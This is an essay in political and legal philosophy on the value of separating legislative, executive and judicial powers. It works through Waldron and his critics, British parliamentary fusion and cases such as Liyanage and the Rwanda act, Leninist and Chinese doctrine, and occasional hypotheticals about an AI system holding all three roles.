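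Kavanagh thinks separate institutions have to cooperate in what she calls "the joint enterprise of governing", and that they owe one another leeway and support. A judge who considers seals a waste of money should still apply the rule, because the council was entitled to make that choice, and should read it in a way that respects what the council was trying to achieve. Kavanagh finds the same idea in a 1952 opinion by Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court, who wrote that the Constitution requires of its branches "separateness but interdependence, autonomy but reciprocity".

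Cooperation between branches can go too far. Kavanagh says that one branch may have to avoid criticising another when the criticism would stop the other from doing its job well. But a trader whom the inspectors have treated badly needs a judge who will say so in public. Kavanagh keeps checks and balances in her theory partly for such cases, but she gives no general test for when respect between branches becomes excessive.

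The value of coordination cannot explain why there should be several institutions, since a ruler who does everything has nobody to coordinate with. It therefore gives no reason to object to an AI system that did all three jobs. Such a system would still lack the accountability to voters that Kavanagh finds in an elected assembly, even if it drafted laws well.

### Carolan on powers and people

Carolan thinks any theory of separation that aims to do more than spread power has to answer the question "why give these powers to these people?" He says people who want to separate functions concentrate on the powers, while people who favour checks concentrate on who holds them. He wants a theory that deals with personnel, process and purpose together, and accepts that it will be less precise as a result. Adding agencies, ombudsmen and political parties to the list of branches would describe modern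 government better, but Carolan thinks it would do little to control concentrations of power.

Carolan also warns that the three-branch picture can make matters worse. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let either house of Congress cancel an executive decision to allow someone to stay in the country. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it struck down one that gave power over spending cuts to an official whom Congress could remove. He quotes the critic William Haltom, who accused the Court of "enforcing separation for the sake of separation" and so helping the executive to grow.

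Waldron can value separation for itself without defending the Court's reasoning in *Chadha*. On his principle, the House of Representatives was wrong to vote on whether six particular people could stay in the country, because that kind of decision belongs in a hearing. He would have less reason to object if a house of Congress had used the same kind of veto to cancel a general regulation.

Carolan's own approach has two parts, the independence of institutions and their authority. An AI system's skill would help explain why someone might give it these powers, but would not settle whether the people who control it should have them. His warning about misleading appearances also applies to a town that keeps its council, inspectorate and court while all three follow one model's advice.

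### Möllers on individual and collective self-determination

The German constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers starts from self-government. Kavanagh quotes his remark that the separation of powers does not only restrain political power but is also "an instrument that constitutes this power". In outline, his argument in *The Three Branches* (2013) runs as follows:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if it respects their self-determination.
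2. People determine their lives together, by making general rules as equals, and individually, by pursuing their own plans and defending their rights.
3. Neither kind of self-determination takes priority over the other.
4. The two kinds need different procedures.
5. Therefore a legitimate government needs distinct branches.

The council and the court differ in procedure. The council makes rules for everybody's future conduct and is fairly free to choose their content, while the court judges one person's past conduct and is bound by existing rules. Möllers places the executive between them because it turns general laws into particular acts.

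The move from distinct procedures to distinct branches is easiest to defend for the assembly. If the council also decided the trader's case, a majority would have the last word on his individual rights, and collective self-determination would have taken priority after all. The argument gives less reason to separate the inspector from the judge. But it does explain, as Waldron's stages do not, why people should elect those who make the rules, because without a vote the trader has no share in making them.

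Superior skill does not satisfy the demand for self-government. An infallible matchmaker might choose better spouses than people choose for themselves, but if she married people off without asking them, they would still lose something, even in happy marriages. Similarly, citizens no longer make their own rules if an excellent AI system makes them all. They could vote to give the system that job, but they would then govern themselves only on the day of the vote. An assembly that asks the system for several drafts and chooses among them gives up much less self-government.

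### Bowie and Renan on who draws the lines

Bowie and Renan, two Harvard law professors, also appeal to self-government in *The Separation-Of-Powers Counterrevolution*, but they focus on who decides what separation requires. They think Congress and the president should decide together, by passing statutes that later statutes can change. They call this view "republican" because it relies on representative institutions to bargain and compromise. They reject the "juristocratic" view, on which judges may strike down such a statute for breaking an unwritten limit on what one branch can do to another.

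Bowie and Renan trace the judges' role to a reaction against Reconstruction, the attempt after the Civil War to turn the American South into a racially equal democracy. Congress passed statutes to stop President Andrew Johnson from obstructing its policies. Johnson violated one of them, claiming that he wanted the Supreme Court to consider whether the statute breached the separation of powers, and Congress impeached and nearly convicted him. Historians sympathetic to the defeated South later portrayed Johnson as a hero. William Howard Taft adopted their view, and as Chief Justice he wrote *Myers v. United States* (1926), the first decision to limit Congress's power to structure the executive branch.

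A doctrine can have an ugly history and still be right, so their case depends more on the values they name, which are the rule of law, political equality and "nondomination" (freedom from other people's arbitrary power). If five judges can overrule an arrangement that both elected branches accept, ordinary voters have less say in how their government works.

The current Supreme Court is moving the other way. Its majority wants Congress to make the important rules, the president to control the executive branch, and judges to decide what the law means without automatic deference to agencies. McGinnis and Yang (2026) defend the majority in *The Counter-Reformation of American Administrative Law*.

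One objection to the republican view is that Congress and the president would be judging their own case. If one party controlled both, they could let a friendly agency write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and decide the cases. Bowie and Renan rely on negotiation and public opinion to prevent this, but these may work too slowly to help a trader who has to pay his fine now. But courts are also a branch of government, so they too have an interest in how power is divided.

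Their account does not directly contradict Waldron's, since he is concerned with what government should keep apart and they with who should arrange it. But their appeal to nondomination does bear on the trustworthy-ruler test. Philosophers in the tradition they draw on, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's will. A people under a benevolent AI system with the last word would be in a similar position. This suggests popular control as the remedy, though, and that does not require three branches. By this reasoning, Congress might delegate wide powers to one system as long as it could really take them back.

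### Bentham's demand

Bentham judged institutions by their effect on happiness. He objected, in a line that Waldron takes from Vile, that Montesquieu had defended separation without mentioning "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". *Libertarian Separation of Powers* makes a modern version of this objection. It argues that structures such as the separation of powers "are not valued for their own sake" and that a constitutional design succeeds only if it produces goods such as democratic government, individual rights, welfare and liberty.

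If Bentham wants to know what good separation does anyone, Waldron can point to the trader's notice and hearing. If Bentham will only accept an answer in terms of happiness, he is assuming a theory of value that people who care about dignity need not share. The essay's list of goods is broader, but it causes Waldron less trouble than it seems to, because a structure can have constitutive value as part of one of those goods, as electing lawmakers is part of democratic government.

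Bentham's own theory would preserve some of the stages. He thought a main purpose of law was to make people's expectations secure, which is a good reason to publish rules in advance and keep to them. He would have more difficulty defending a hearing for someone whose guilt was certain, unless people would be unhappy without hearings. In his view, an AI system that made people happier by combining the functions would do nothing wrong.

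### Posner and Vermeule's executive

Posner and Vermeule doubt that there is much separation of powers left to defend. According to Healy (2011) in *Hail to the Tyrant*, they open *The Executive Unbound* (2010) with the claim that we live "in an age after the separation of powers". The executive has the largest bureaucracy and responds first to crises. In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq (2012) says they conclude that law, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the executive in practice.

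They think Madison was wrong to expect ambitious officials to defend the institutions they belonged to, and *Separation of Powers Metatheory* quotes their view that the system "collapsed" as a result. For example, a senator may do more for her career by helping a president of her own party than by guarding the Senate's powers.

According to the University of Chicago Magazine, they think political pressures restrain the executive as strongly as legal limits would. In a 2011 interview with Harvard Law School, one of them said that modern presidents have sweeping legal powers but are slaves to opinion polls.

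Posner's *The Executive Unbound, revisited* lists later events that fit the theory. Presidential administrations took military action in Libya on grounds that many people saw as evading the War Powers Resolution, and regulated greenhouse gases under a 1970 statute after Congress refused to pass a new scheme. These examples show that a president can do a great deal without Congress, but not that law has stopped mattering.

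Huq's review opens in the White House on 25 September 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. Four days later the House of Representatives voted down the administration's rescue bill, and the Treasury had to wait for Congress to pass another. That statute gave the Treasury wide discretion over $700 billion, so both sides can cite the episode as evidence. The Supreme Court's recent decisions on agencies are harder for Posner and Vermeule to explain, although the Court does not restrain the president by strengthening the president's control of the executive branch.

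Political restraint also has gaps. Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* notes that, in the more moderate version of the book's theory, political limits are weaker in foreign policy and almost vanish in emergencies. Public opinion may also do little to protect one person. Voters can punish a president for an unpopular war, but pollsters don't ask them about a trader's scale. Polls restrain presidents because presidents want public support, but an AI system with final authority would not face elections.

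### Waldron's reply

Waldron calls Posner and Vermeule's criticism of Madison's argument about ambition "devastating", but he thinks it misses the principle he himself defends, because they treat the separation of powers mainly as a system of checks. They also say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and that we should not weep for an arrangement we can no longer have. Waldron answers that our concerns about undifferentiated government, in which a leader wins an election and then simply acts, remain even if we can do nothing about them.

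The slogan does not show that nothing is lost, but Waldron's reply leaves open how large the loss is and whether a fast and capable executive makes up for it.

Posner and Vermeule's slogan does not apply where separation is still possible. Suppose a town has a council, inspectors and an appeals panel that all work tolerably well, and it replaces them with one AI system because the system does each job better. The town could have kept the old arrangement. On Waldron's account, it has chosen to stop governing its traders in distinct stages, and making better decisions does not restore those stages.

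## Parliamentary systems that join legislature and executive

Hundreds of millions of people already live under governments that join two of the three powers, and few of them feel wronged by it. In Britain, Canada and most other parliamentary democracies, the prime minister leads the majority in the legislature and stays in office only while that majority supports her. Most of her ministers usually sit there too. This arrangement is the fusion of powers, and a critic of Waldron can build an objection on it:

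1. If joining the legislature and the executive were wrong in itself, these countries would wrong their citizens just by having parliamentary government.
2. They do not.
3. Therefore joining the two is not wrong in itself.
4. Therefore the separation of powers has no value in itself.

The second premise is hard to deny, because anyone who denies it has to name a wrong that Canadians suffer and Americans escape. After Montesquieu took Britain as his model of liberty, it began drawing its executive from the legislature and remained about as free as its neighbours, though he would have denied the premise. The rest of the argument is weaker, because it depends on what a parliamentary system joins.

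### How a cabinet makes law

The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic description of fusion in *The Cabinet*, the first chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867). He thought the constitution worked well because of the "nearly complete fusion" of the legislature and the executive, and he disagreed with the books of his time that praised England for keeping them apart. The cabinet was a committee that the legislature chose, in effect, to run the country. He compared it to a hyphen or a buckle because it joined the two branches.

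The cabinet is an unusual committee because it can dissolve the House of Commons and call an election. Bagehot wrote that it is "a creature, but it has the power of destroying its creators". Because the cabinet and the Commons could each end the other's time in office, he denied that the legislature had simply absorbed the executive.

Suppose a British minister wants a law requiring a seal on every market scale. Her department must first bid for a place in the government's programme of bills. According to the British government's guide *Legislative process*, a cabinet committee considers the bids and recommends a programme to the full cabinet. New Zealand has a similar system, in which a cabinet committee gives each bill a priority, according to its Cabinet Office's *Purpose of the legislation programme*. If the British department's bid succeeds, it sends instructions to the government's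 own drafting lawyers. The government may publish its proposals for consultation first, but it doesn't have to, according to the House of Commons Information Office's *Parliamentary Stages of a Government Bill* (2015). The drafters belong to the Cabinet Office, and a summary of their work by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel (2011) placed them in the same group as the offices that manage the government's business in Parliament. So ministers and their lawyers may settle on the words "every scale on a stall" before most members of Parliament have seen them.

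The bill then goes to the House of Commons, where the government largely controls the timetable. Hansard Society's *What are Business of the House motions in the House of Commons* traces this control to a series of changes that ended in 1902, when government business gained priority at every sitting unless the rules said otherwise. The Commons rules published by UK Parliament now give 35 days in each session to subjects chosen by backbenchers, the members who hold no office, but the government decides when those days fall. After debating the principle of a bill, MPs usually vote on a motion that limits the time for its remaining stages in the Commons. A committee examines the wording, the whole House considers amendments, and the House of Lords goes through similar stages before the monarch assents. Throughout, party managers called whips tell the government's MPs how to vote.

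The majority can still refuse to follow the cabinet. Lilly's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable* describes British MPs' efforts to take over the timetable during the dispute about leaving the European Union. In 2019 they twice controlled it long enough to pass acts that the government opposed. A cabinet therefore controls the legislature only as long as enough members of the majority go along with it.

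### Distinct stages with the same people

A defender of Waldron can reply that parliamentary government lets the same people make and carry out the law but keeps the two functions separate. The minister who promotes the seal bill will later lead the department that enforces it, but she cannot fine anyone under it before it becomes law. Parliament must first debate a public text, and the debate includes opponents who want to replace her. If the bill passes, the trader has notice of a rule with fixed wording, and a court that did not write the rule hears any case against the trader.

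Waldron takes roughly this view. He says that where the executive is a committee of the ruling party, the legislature may drift towards the government's agenda. He thinks this is not necessarily bad, provided that ministers can tell a proposal for general legislation from a plan to deal with a particular person. He objects when the executive's need to "get certain things done" overwhelms the legislature, for example when ministers want whatever powers it takes to act against one person. A fused system therefore depends heavily on keeping legislative and executive tasks separate in thought, which he says elsewhere is hard to do.

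Bagehot unintentionally gives a reason to worry about this. He wrote that the legislature, though nominally chosen to make laws, "finds its principal business in making and in keeping an executive". An MP may agree with the trader that a seal is pointless on a scale that no customer sees, but still vote against exempting it for the unrelated reason that a defeat would embarrass the prime minister.

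Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, went much further in 1962. In January the government, a cabinet responsible to Parliament on the British model, foiled a coup by police and army officers. It published the names of thirty alleged conspirators and promised severe punishment for the guilty. In March, Parliament passed an act for their trial that legalised their detention after the fact and backdated a new offence to cover the plot. Anyone convicted of it would lose all his property and go to prison for at least ten years. Prosecutors could use confessions to senior police officers, which the ordinary law excluded, and the justice minister could choose three judges to sit without a jury. Most of these rules would lapse once the courts had dealt with the coup.

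Ceylon's Supreme Court rejected the minister's power to choose the judges. Parliament gave that power to the Chief Justice but kept the other special rules, and in 1965 the court convicted eleven men and acquitted thirteen. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from Ceylon, quashed the convictions in *Don John Francis Douglas Liyanage and others v The Queen* (1965). It found that the constitution left judicial power with the courts and that the 1962 acts had infringed that power, but it refused to hold that Ceylon's Parliament was bound by unwritten principles of justice.

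Ceylon's Parliament went through every formal stage, voting on a text and publishing it, and judges then held a long trial. The fault was that the legislators had in mind thirty men whose names they knew. Waldron's idea of the integrity of a function explains this fault better than a rule about who may sit in Parliament, since the acts would have been just as bad if no minister had been a member. American state legislatures passed their bills of attainder without any cabinet to lead them. Fusion is therefore not what makes such laws wrong, though it may make them quicker to pass.

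The judgment also bears on the trustworthy-ruler test. The Privy Council presumed that Ceylon's legislators believed they were "acting rightly" in a grave crisis, but said this made no difference. This seems to imply that even well-meaning lawmakers must leave judging to judges, but part of its reason was that what Parliament does once it may do again "in a lesser crisis". That worry about future abuse no longer applies if we stipulate that no legislature will ever go too far.

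The prison sentences give a better reason. The trial judges wrote that they would have liked to distinguish the men who organised the plot from those who were induced to join it, but the act required at least ten years for everyone. Even if the judges agreed with a minor conspirator that his part was trivial, they still had to give him ten years. He would have grounds for complaint even if he deserved ten years, because nobody had the authority to decide what he deserved after hearing him.

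The Privy Council said that whether a law aimed at particular people usurps the courts' role depends on the law's purpose, the situation it addresses, and how far it directs the judges in specific proceedings. This test is harder to evade than a more exact rule would be, since a drafter can describe thirty men without naming them, though lawyers may find it unhelpfully vague.

### Keeping the courts apart

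A defender of Waldron can also reply that parliamentary democracies join only two of the powers. The objection starts from the claim that legislature and executive may be joined and concludes that no separation has value in itself. Someone could accept that claim and still value separate courts for their own sake, or as part of living under law. Levy treats judicial independence from direct legislative and executive influence as the minimum for a state to count as constitutional, and adds that people who hold executive power must not be above the law. Canada and the United States can both meet this standard, although they arrange the other two branches very differently.

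Britain is an awkward example for this reply because until recently it did not fully separate its courts either. If separate courts matter so much, Britain seems to have wronged people for centuries. Before the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the Lord Chancellor presided over the House of Lords, sat in the cabinet as head of the department responsible for the courts, and headed the judiciary in England and Wales. He could also sit as a judge in the country's highest court.

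In later years, Lord Chancellors seldom sat as judges, and convention kept them out of cases that closely concerned the government. A litigant whose case never came before the Lord Chancellor had little to complain of, though he had some reason to wonder whether the other judges felt free to disagree with a cabinet minister who led their profession and had a large say in their promotion. That worry is about influence, so it belongs to the protective case for separation.

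In *McGonnell v United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint closer to the trader's. McGonnell grew flowers on Guernsey, a self-governing island, and wanted permission to live in a converted packing shed, which the island's development plan did not allow. The official who presided over his planning appeal had earlier presided over the island's legislature when it adopted that plan. Nobody suggested that the official was actually biased, but the European court held that McGonnell had not had a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, because the official's earlier role could cast doubt on his impartiality. This reasoning protects people who cannot be sure of their judge, so it does not directly cover the people in the trustworthy-ruler test, who can be sure. The case still suggests that lawyers, and not only philosophers, would be concerned about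 the market official's double role.

The 2005 act made the Lord Chief Justice head of the judiciary, and the House of Lords began to elect its own speaker. A new Supreme Court opened outside Parliament in 2009. British judges were then more clearly separate from the legislature than at any time in the country's modern history, but Parliament soon passed a statute that dictated what they had to find.

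The British government planned to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims and take in those who qualified. In November 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the policy unlawful because the evidence about Rwanda's asylum system showed a real risk that Rwanda would send genuine refugees back to the countries they had fled. The government then signed a treaty with Rwanda to provide better safeguards, and Parliament passed the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024. The act required every decision-maker, including the courts, to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as a safe country. Asylum seekers could still offer compelling evidence that Rwanda was unsafe for them because of their own circumstances, but they could not argue in a British court that Rwanda would send them back to danger.

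In the government's defence, the treaty was new, so Parliament was judging a different situation from the one the court had considered. British law had also long told officials to treat certain European countries as safe, and nobody thinks a legislature must leave every general question of fact to judges. The seal rule itself rests on a factual belief that unsealed scales are often wrong. The Rwanda act also named no individuals, unlike the acts in Ceylon.

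This defence would be stronger if the act had allowed for the facts to turn out differently. The House of Lords tried to make the finding that Rwanda was safe depend on independent confirmation that the promised safeguards were in place, but the Commons rejected the change. The finding would therefore bind judges even if later evidence proved it false. A legislature can sensibly define a safe country or set how much evidence an applicant needs. But by declaring Rwanda safe and forbidding anyone to reopen the question, Parliament did part of a court's work without holding a hearing. The act also fits Waldron's description of an executive-minded legislature, because ministers wanted it to get the flights started.

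The scheme ended before anyone was forcibly removed to Rwanda. A new government abandoned it after the July 2024 election, and Parliament repealed the act through the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025. This counts in favour of parliamentary government, since voters replaced the ministers and the new majority could change the law without bargaining with a separately elected president. But repeal would have come too late for someone already sent abroad after a hearing in which he could not make his main argument.

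The reply about courts needs restating in light of the Rwanda case. As well as being separate from the legislature and having their own building, judges must be free to decide the question before them. A legislature can take that freedom away even when no judge is a member of it.

### A cost that other goods outweigh

One can also accept that citizens lose something when the two powers are fused, and argue that they get something better in return. Contrary to the objection's assumption, keeping the powers apart can have value in itself even if joining them wrongs nobody. A family that moves abroad for work may lose the daily company of old friends, which they valued for its own sake, though nobody has wronged them.

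Bagehot thought that joining the legislature and executive had three likely benefits. First, when the people who run the government cannot raise the taxes they need, they quarrel with the people who can, and voters don't know whom to blame. A cabinet with a majority cannot blame a separate legislature in this way. Second, debates educate the public when a government's survival depends on them, whereas people ignore debates that change nothing. Third, Parliament can change the government at once in a crisis. During the Crimean War it removed a peace-minded cabinet, or as people said at the time, "We turned out the Quaker, and put in the pugilist." An American president would have stayed until the end of his term.

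Bagehot wrote as an advocate, and he was describing America during the Civil War and its aftermath. Levy is less hopeful about parliaments today, though he agrees that they bring down prime ministers much more often than legislatures remove presidents. He notes that a party may drop an unpopular leader to save its seats but keep a lawless one who wins elections. Prime ministers in trouble can also suspend a sitting of parliament or, in some countries, call an election when it suits them.

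If Waldron's defender says that fusion has a drawback apart from these dangers, he has to identify it. Otherwise he could save any supposed value from any counterexample by saying that something else outweighed it. The best candidate is the loss of a real debate about the rule. If the whips have already settled the vote, the trader's MP can say in the chamber that some scales only weigh deliveries, but this has no chance of changing the text. The trader has lost something even if the minister's text is sensible, though not much, since he still gets notice and a hearing.

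Separate elections do not guarantee that debate. Levinson and Pildes, whom Waldron cites on how parties undo the separation of branches, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that competition between parties has largely replaced the competition Madison expected between branches. The branches oppose each other when different parties hold the presidency and Congress, but when one party holds both, the system works more like a parliamentary one. Legislators may therefore think like ministers even where the constitution bars ministers from the legislature. This weakens the objection's comparison, because a country whose constitution separates the branches may still fuse them in practice for years at a time.

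A country can also separate the two branches more fully without having a president. In *Beyond Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (2021), the German political scientist Steffen Ganghof proposes what he calls semi-parliamentary government. Voters elect two chambers. Only one can dismiss the prime minister and cabinet, while the other has a strong say over legislation. He thinks the separation in presidential systems does not justify giving executive power to one person whom the legislature cannot remove for political reasons. Australia and several of its states, such as Victoria and New South Wales, come close to the semi-parliamentary design.

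Under such a system, a member of the second chamber can vote to exempt the trader's scale without bringing down the government, so she is freer to judge the exemption on its merits. But the design may not always work. In 1975 the Australian Senate held up the government's budget, and the governor-general dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam. A second chamber that can cut off a government's money can threaten its survival, so the design probably has to limit that power. Ganghof is mainly concerned with how democracies should represent voters and form majorities, not with what officials owe to a person they punish. Still, he shows that citizens may be able to keep some of the benefits of a removable cabinet while having lawmakers who are partly independent of it.

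### The version of the claim that survives

The parliamentary examples show that lawmakers and ministers need not be different people for a government to treat its citizens properly. Any value in keeping the two groups apart is mostly instrumental. Separation may help lawmakers think in general terms, and Ganghof's design suggests that a country can get some of this benefit while keeping cabinet government.

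Parliamentary systems are compatible with a narrower claim about functions, that separating them has constitutive value because it is part of what it is to live under law. Legislators settle a general rule before anyone applies it to a particular person, and a court then hears that person and is free to decide what happened and what the rule means. A trader in Canada can have all of this even though his prime minister sits in the legislature. The conspirators in Ceylon lost part of it when legislators wrote rules for their trial with them in mind, and the Rwanda act would have taken part of it from asylum seekers. The narrower claim therefore explains why parliamentary government is usually acceptable and why these particular acts were not.

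This defends the view against one objection but does not prove it. Parliamentary democracies generally keep their courts separate from their governments, so they cannot show whether people would lose anything if a perfectly fair executive also judged cases. The answer to that question depends on the arguments about dignity and having somebody else to appeal to.

Vile, in *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers* (1967), calls Bagehot a turning point in English constitutional thought but maintains that nobody can study British government adequately while ignoring the separation of powers. The claim about functions helps to explain why, and it also exposes a weakness in Britain's arrangements. The judges in *Liyanage* could treat an act of Ceylon's Parliament as invalid because the country's written constitution limited its legislature, whereas British judges have no general power to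 strike down an act. When a British government has a loyal majority, the separation between making a rule and deciding a case under it depends largely on whether members of that majority still notice the difference.

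## The rejection of separated powers in Leninist and Chinese doctrine

Communist governments, unlike any British government, declared themselves against the separation of powers. Soviet jurists taught that it protected the rich, and Chinese leaders still reject it by name. Yet the Soviet Union divided work among a legislature, ministries and courts, and China still does, so what they rejected needs careful definition.

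### From the Paris Commune to the Soviet constitution

The doctrine grew out of the Paris Commune, an elected council that governed the city for about two months in the spring of 1871. It took power after France lost a war with Prussia and ruled until the French army crushed it. In *The Civil War in France*, Marx praised it as "a working, not a parliamentary body, executive and legislative at the same time". Its members earned a workman's wage, and voters could recall them. Judges were also to be elected and subject to recall. Marx thought the judges would lose only a "sham independence", since they had sworn loyalty to one French government after another and broken each oath.

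Marx was mainly attacking the executive. Under the French constitution of 1848, voters elected an assembly and, separately, a president, Louis Bonaparte. The assembly kept adding to the executive's powers of repression while giving up its own defences, and in 1851 Bonaparte dissolved it. Madison would have given the assembly better defences, whereas Marx preferred no separate executive and relied on voters to control all officeholders.

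In *The State and Revolution* (1917), Lenin made this a model for all socialist states. He thought parliaments talked to fool the public while departments and general staffs did the real work of government. He wanted to keep elected assemblies but end the division of labour between legislature and executive, so that representatives would have to execute their own laws, see the results and answer for them. Locke had opposed combining the two powers because he feared that lawmakers would exempt themselves from the law, but Lenin thought that lawmakers who never executed it would not know or care whether it worked in practice.

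Lenin had much less to say about the trader's appeal. He repeated Marx's remarks about elected judges and claimed that most functions of the state had been reduced to "registration, filing, and checking", which any literate person could perform. Deciding whether "every scale on a stall" covers a scale that no customer sees requires interpreting the words, which is not one of those tasks.

Other Marxists disagreed with Lenin about how much of the existing state to destroy. Kautsky, in *The Labour Revolution*, expected workers who won political power to use it to transform the state, whereas Lenin insisted that they had to smash the old state machinery first.

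Lenin also used the term "democratic centralism" to mean that self-governing communes would freely unite under a common centre. It later became a rule that lower bodies must obey higher ones. Article 3 of the *Constitution USSR 1977* (1977) included this duty in its definition, along with the election of all state bodies, from the lowest to the highest, and their accountability to the people. The preamble also affirmed the Communist Party's leading role, so the Party directed even the highest state bodies.

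Andrei Vyshinskii (often spelled Vyshinsky), Stalin's chief prosecutor, had to explain how this doctrine fitted a state with distinct offices. The 1936 constitution gave the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, the sole power to make statutes, because Stalin thought the law would be stable only if one body made it. Vyshinskii called this a division of labour rather than a separation of powers, since all the offices drew their authority from the same source. In a 1938 textbook, excerpted as *Vyshinskii on the New Law*, he described the dictatorship of the proletariat as "authority unlimited by any statutes whatever", but added that it made laws, required people to obey them, and punished breaches. On paper, this resembles the more orderly of Waldron's two Hobbesian rulers, who holds every power but publishes his laws and sets up courts.

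In practice, Soviet officials often skipped the stages or faked them. In July 1937 the secret police issued an order that gave each region a quota of people to shoot, initially about 76,000 in total, before anyone had accused most of them of a crime. Panels of three officials then sentenced people in their absence. The accused did appear in court in the Moscow show trials, which Vyshinskii prosecuted, but the historian Robert Conquest, whom the Library of Congress (2024) quotes, wrote that the investigators had fabricated all the charges. These crimes are strong evidence for the protective case. But they cannot show what is wrong with unified power in itself, for the same reason that Hitler's crimes cannot, so the doctrine's own arguments should still be considered.

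### The argument for undivided power

The clearest early statement comes from a Bolshevik jurist. Reisner (1918), in *Justice in the Proletarian State*, argued that capitalist states divide power because they rest on a compromise between exploiters and exploited, and need to balance the two. The Soviet republic rested on one force, the workers and peasants, so it had nothing to balance. He also thought that judges appointed for life become a caste, cut off from ordinary people, who defend the dominant class while appearing impartial. With the language of 1918 removed, the argument runs as follows:

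1. Political authority belongs to the people as a whole.
2. An elected assembly that the people control can express what they want.
3. A court or executive that can defy the assembly must be acting for somebody else, usually a minority with property or legal training.
4. Therefore every other organ of state should get its powers from the assembly and answer to it.

This argument is better than its history suggests. Bowie and Renan, who are not Leninists, make a similar complaint about American judges who overrule both elected branches. The third premise is often true of particular courts but false as a general claim, because a judge who refuses to fine the trader may be acting only for the assembly, having read its law more carefully than the inspector did.

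Communist states failed by their own standard on the second premise. Marx's Commune had contested elections and recall, but Soviet voters could usually vote only for or against a single approved candidate. The doctrine also removes the bodies that might have insisted on a real election, which weakens the defence that this failure discredits only the Soviet Union and not the doctrine.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not apply to the trader's appeal. People who all want honest scales can still disagree about whether his scale is honest, and he can think the inspector misread the rule without belonging to a hostile class. Rousseau, whom communist theorists claim as an ancestor, recognized this problem. He held that the general will stops being general when it is directed at a particular person or fact, so it cannot judge either. Making judges answerable to the people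 does not solve the problem, because if voters can recall a judge for acquitting an unpopular trader, his hearing depends on what they think of him.

The other argument is that a government without separated powers can act faster. In June 1987 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, told a Yugoslav visitor that the greatest advantage of the socialist system was that officials carried out the leadership's decisions immediately, without one branch of government holding up another. His examples were economic reform and the special economic zones, which China had set up quickly. The previous December, he had complained that the United States really had three governments, which pulled in different directions.

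Separate branches cause delays, and those delays can be harmful for a poor country. But Deng's examples are large national programmes, and a government can open an economic zone in a year and still give a trader three months' notice of a new rule. The value of speed also depends on the quality of the decisions. In August 1980 Deng himself had warned that too much concentration of power leads to arbitrary rule by individuals, and said that bad institutions had affected even Mao Zedong. The argument from speed is strongest under the trustworthy-ruler test, which sets that danger aside, because a wise ruler's decisions are worth carrying out quickly. The remaining objection is that some of the delay is time the trader uses to read the rule and answer the charge.

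### Dividing the work but not the power

For decades, Chinese officials have repeatedly rejected the separation of powers. In March 2011 Wu Bangguo, who chaired the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, told the congress that China would not separate executive, legislative and judicial powers, let parties take turns in office, or adopt a federal or two-chamber system. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told senior judges to resist Western ideas such as the separation of powers and judicial independence. Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, called Zhou's instruction an enormous ideological setback for the judiciary. In February 2023 the party and the government instructed law schools to oppose the same ideas, and in March 2024 the congress wrote party leadership into the law that governs the State Council, China's cabinet.

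Under Article 3 of the Chinese constitution, state institutions practise democratic centralism instead of separating powers. People's congresses create the administrative, supervisory, judicial and procuratorial organs, which are responsible to the congresses. (Procurators prosecute crimes and check that other officials obey the law.) Chinese writers therefore favour dividing work among state organs but reject dividing power among them.

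Suppose a town council sets up an inspectorate and an appeals panel, each with its own staff and procedures. The council appoints and dismisses the members of both and hears their yearly reports. The council has divided the work, but it would divide the power only if the panel could declare a council rule void, or if the council could not dismiss the panel's members for their decisions.

Wu himself said in 2008 that the congress must not take over the work of the administration, the courts or the procurators. Peng Zhen, one of the main drafters of the 1982 constitution, thought dividing the work would prevent excessive centralisation and make government more efficient. The constitution puts parts of all three ideals into practice.

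| Ideal | What the constitution provides | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Congresses legislate, the State Council administers, and courts decide cases | The congress's Standing Committee also has the power to interpret statutes |
| Separate persons | Members of the Standing Committee may not hold office in the other state organs | Ordinary deputies may, and officials from different organs can sit on one party committee |
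| Mutual checks | Courts, procurators and police must restrain one another in criminal cases | No court can strike down a statute, and every organ answers to the congress |

On paper, this is closer to Waldron's principle than to Madison's, since a supreme congress could satisfy Waldron's if it left cases to the courts. There is some sign of that restraint in China, where local congresses used to review individual court cases, but the 2006 national law on their supervisory work did not give them that power.

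Waldron and the Chinese doctrine differ on what counts as a violation. If the council calls the appeals panel about one trader, Waldron would say the council has corrupted the panel's work. Under the Chinese doctrine, the council, as the superior body, may have exceeded its assigned task, but the panel has no authority of its own to refuse.

### Decision, execution and supervision

Chinese leaders have their own way of dividing government in three. In 2007 Hu Jintao, then the party's general secretary, called for a structure in which the powers of decision, execution and supervision would restrain one another and work together. Shenzhen, a large southern city, reorganised its departments along these lines in 2009, assigning some to make policy and others to carry it out.

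The formula suits an organisation with a task to complete, where managers choose a plan, staff carry it out, and inspectors check the staff. But supervision differs from adjudication. A supervisor checks whether the market inspector did her job properly, with the trader as at most a witness, while a judge decides whether the trader broke the rule and has to hear him. An organisation could therefore perform all three of Hu's functions perfectly without giving the trader a hearing.

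The National Supervisory Commission, which China created in March 2018, is one form the third function can take. It investigates everyone who holds public power, including judges, and shares its offices and staff with the party's disciplinary body. Article 127 of the constitution protects the commission from interference by administrative organs, social organisations and individuals, but does not mention the party. The commission can hold suspects for months without access to a lawyer, and an amendment passed in December 2024 lengthened the maximum detention period in serious cases.

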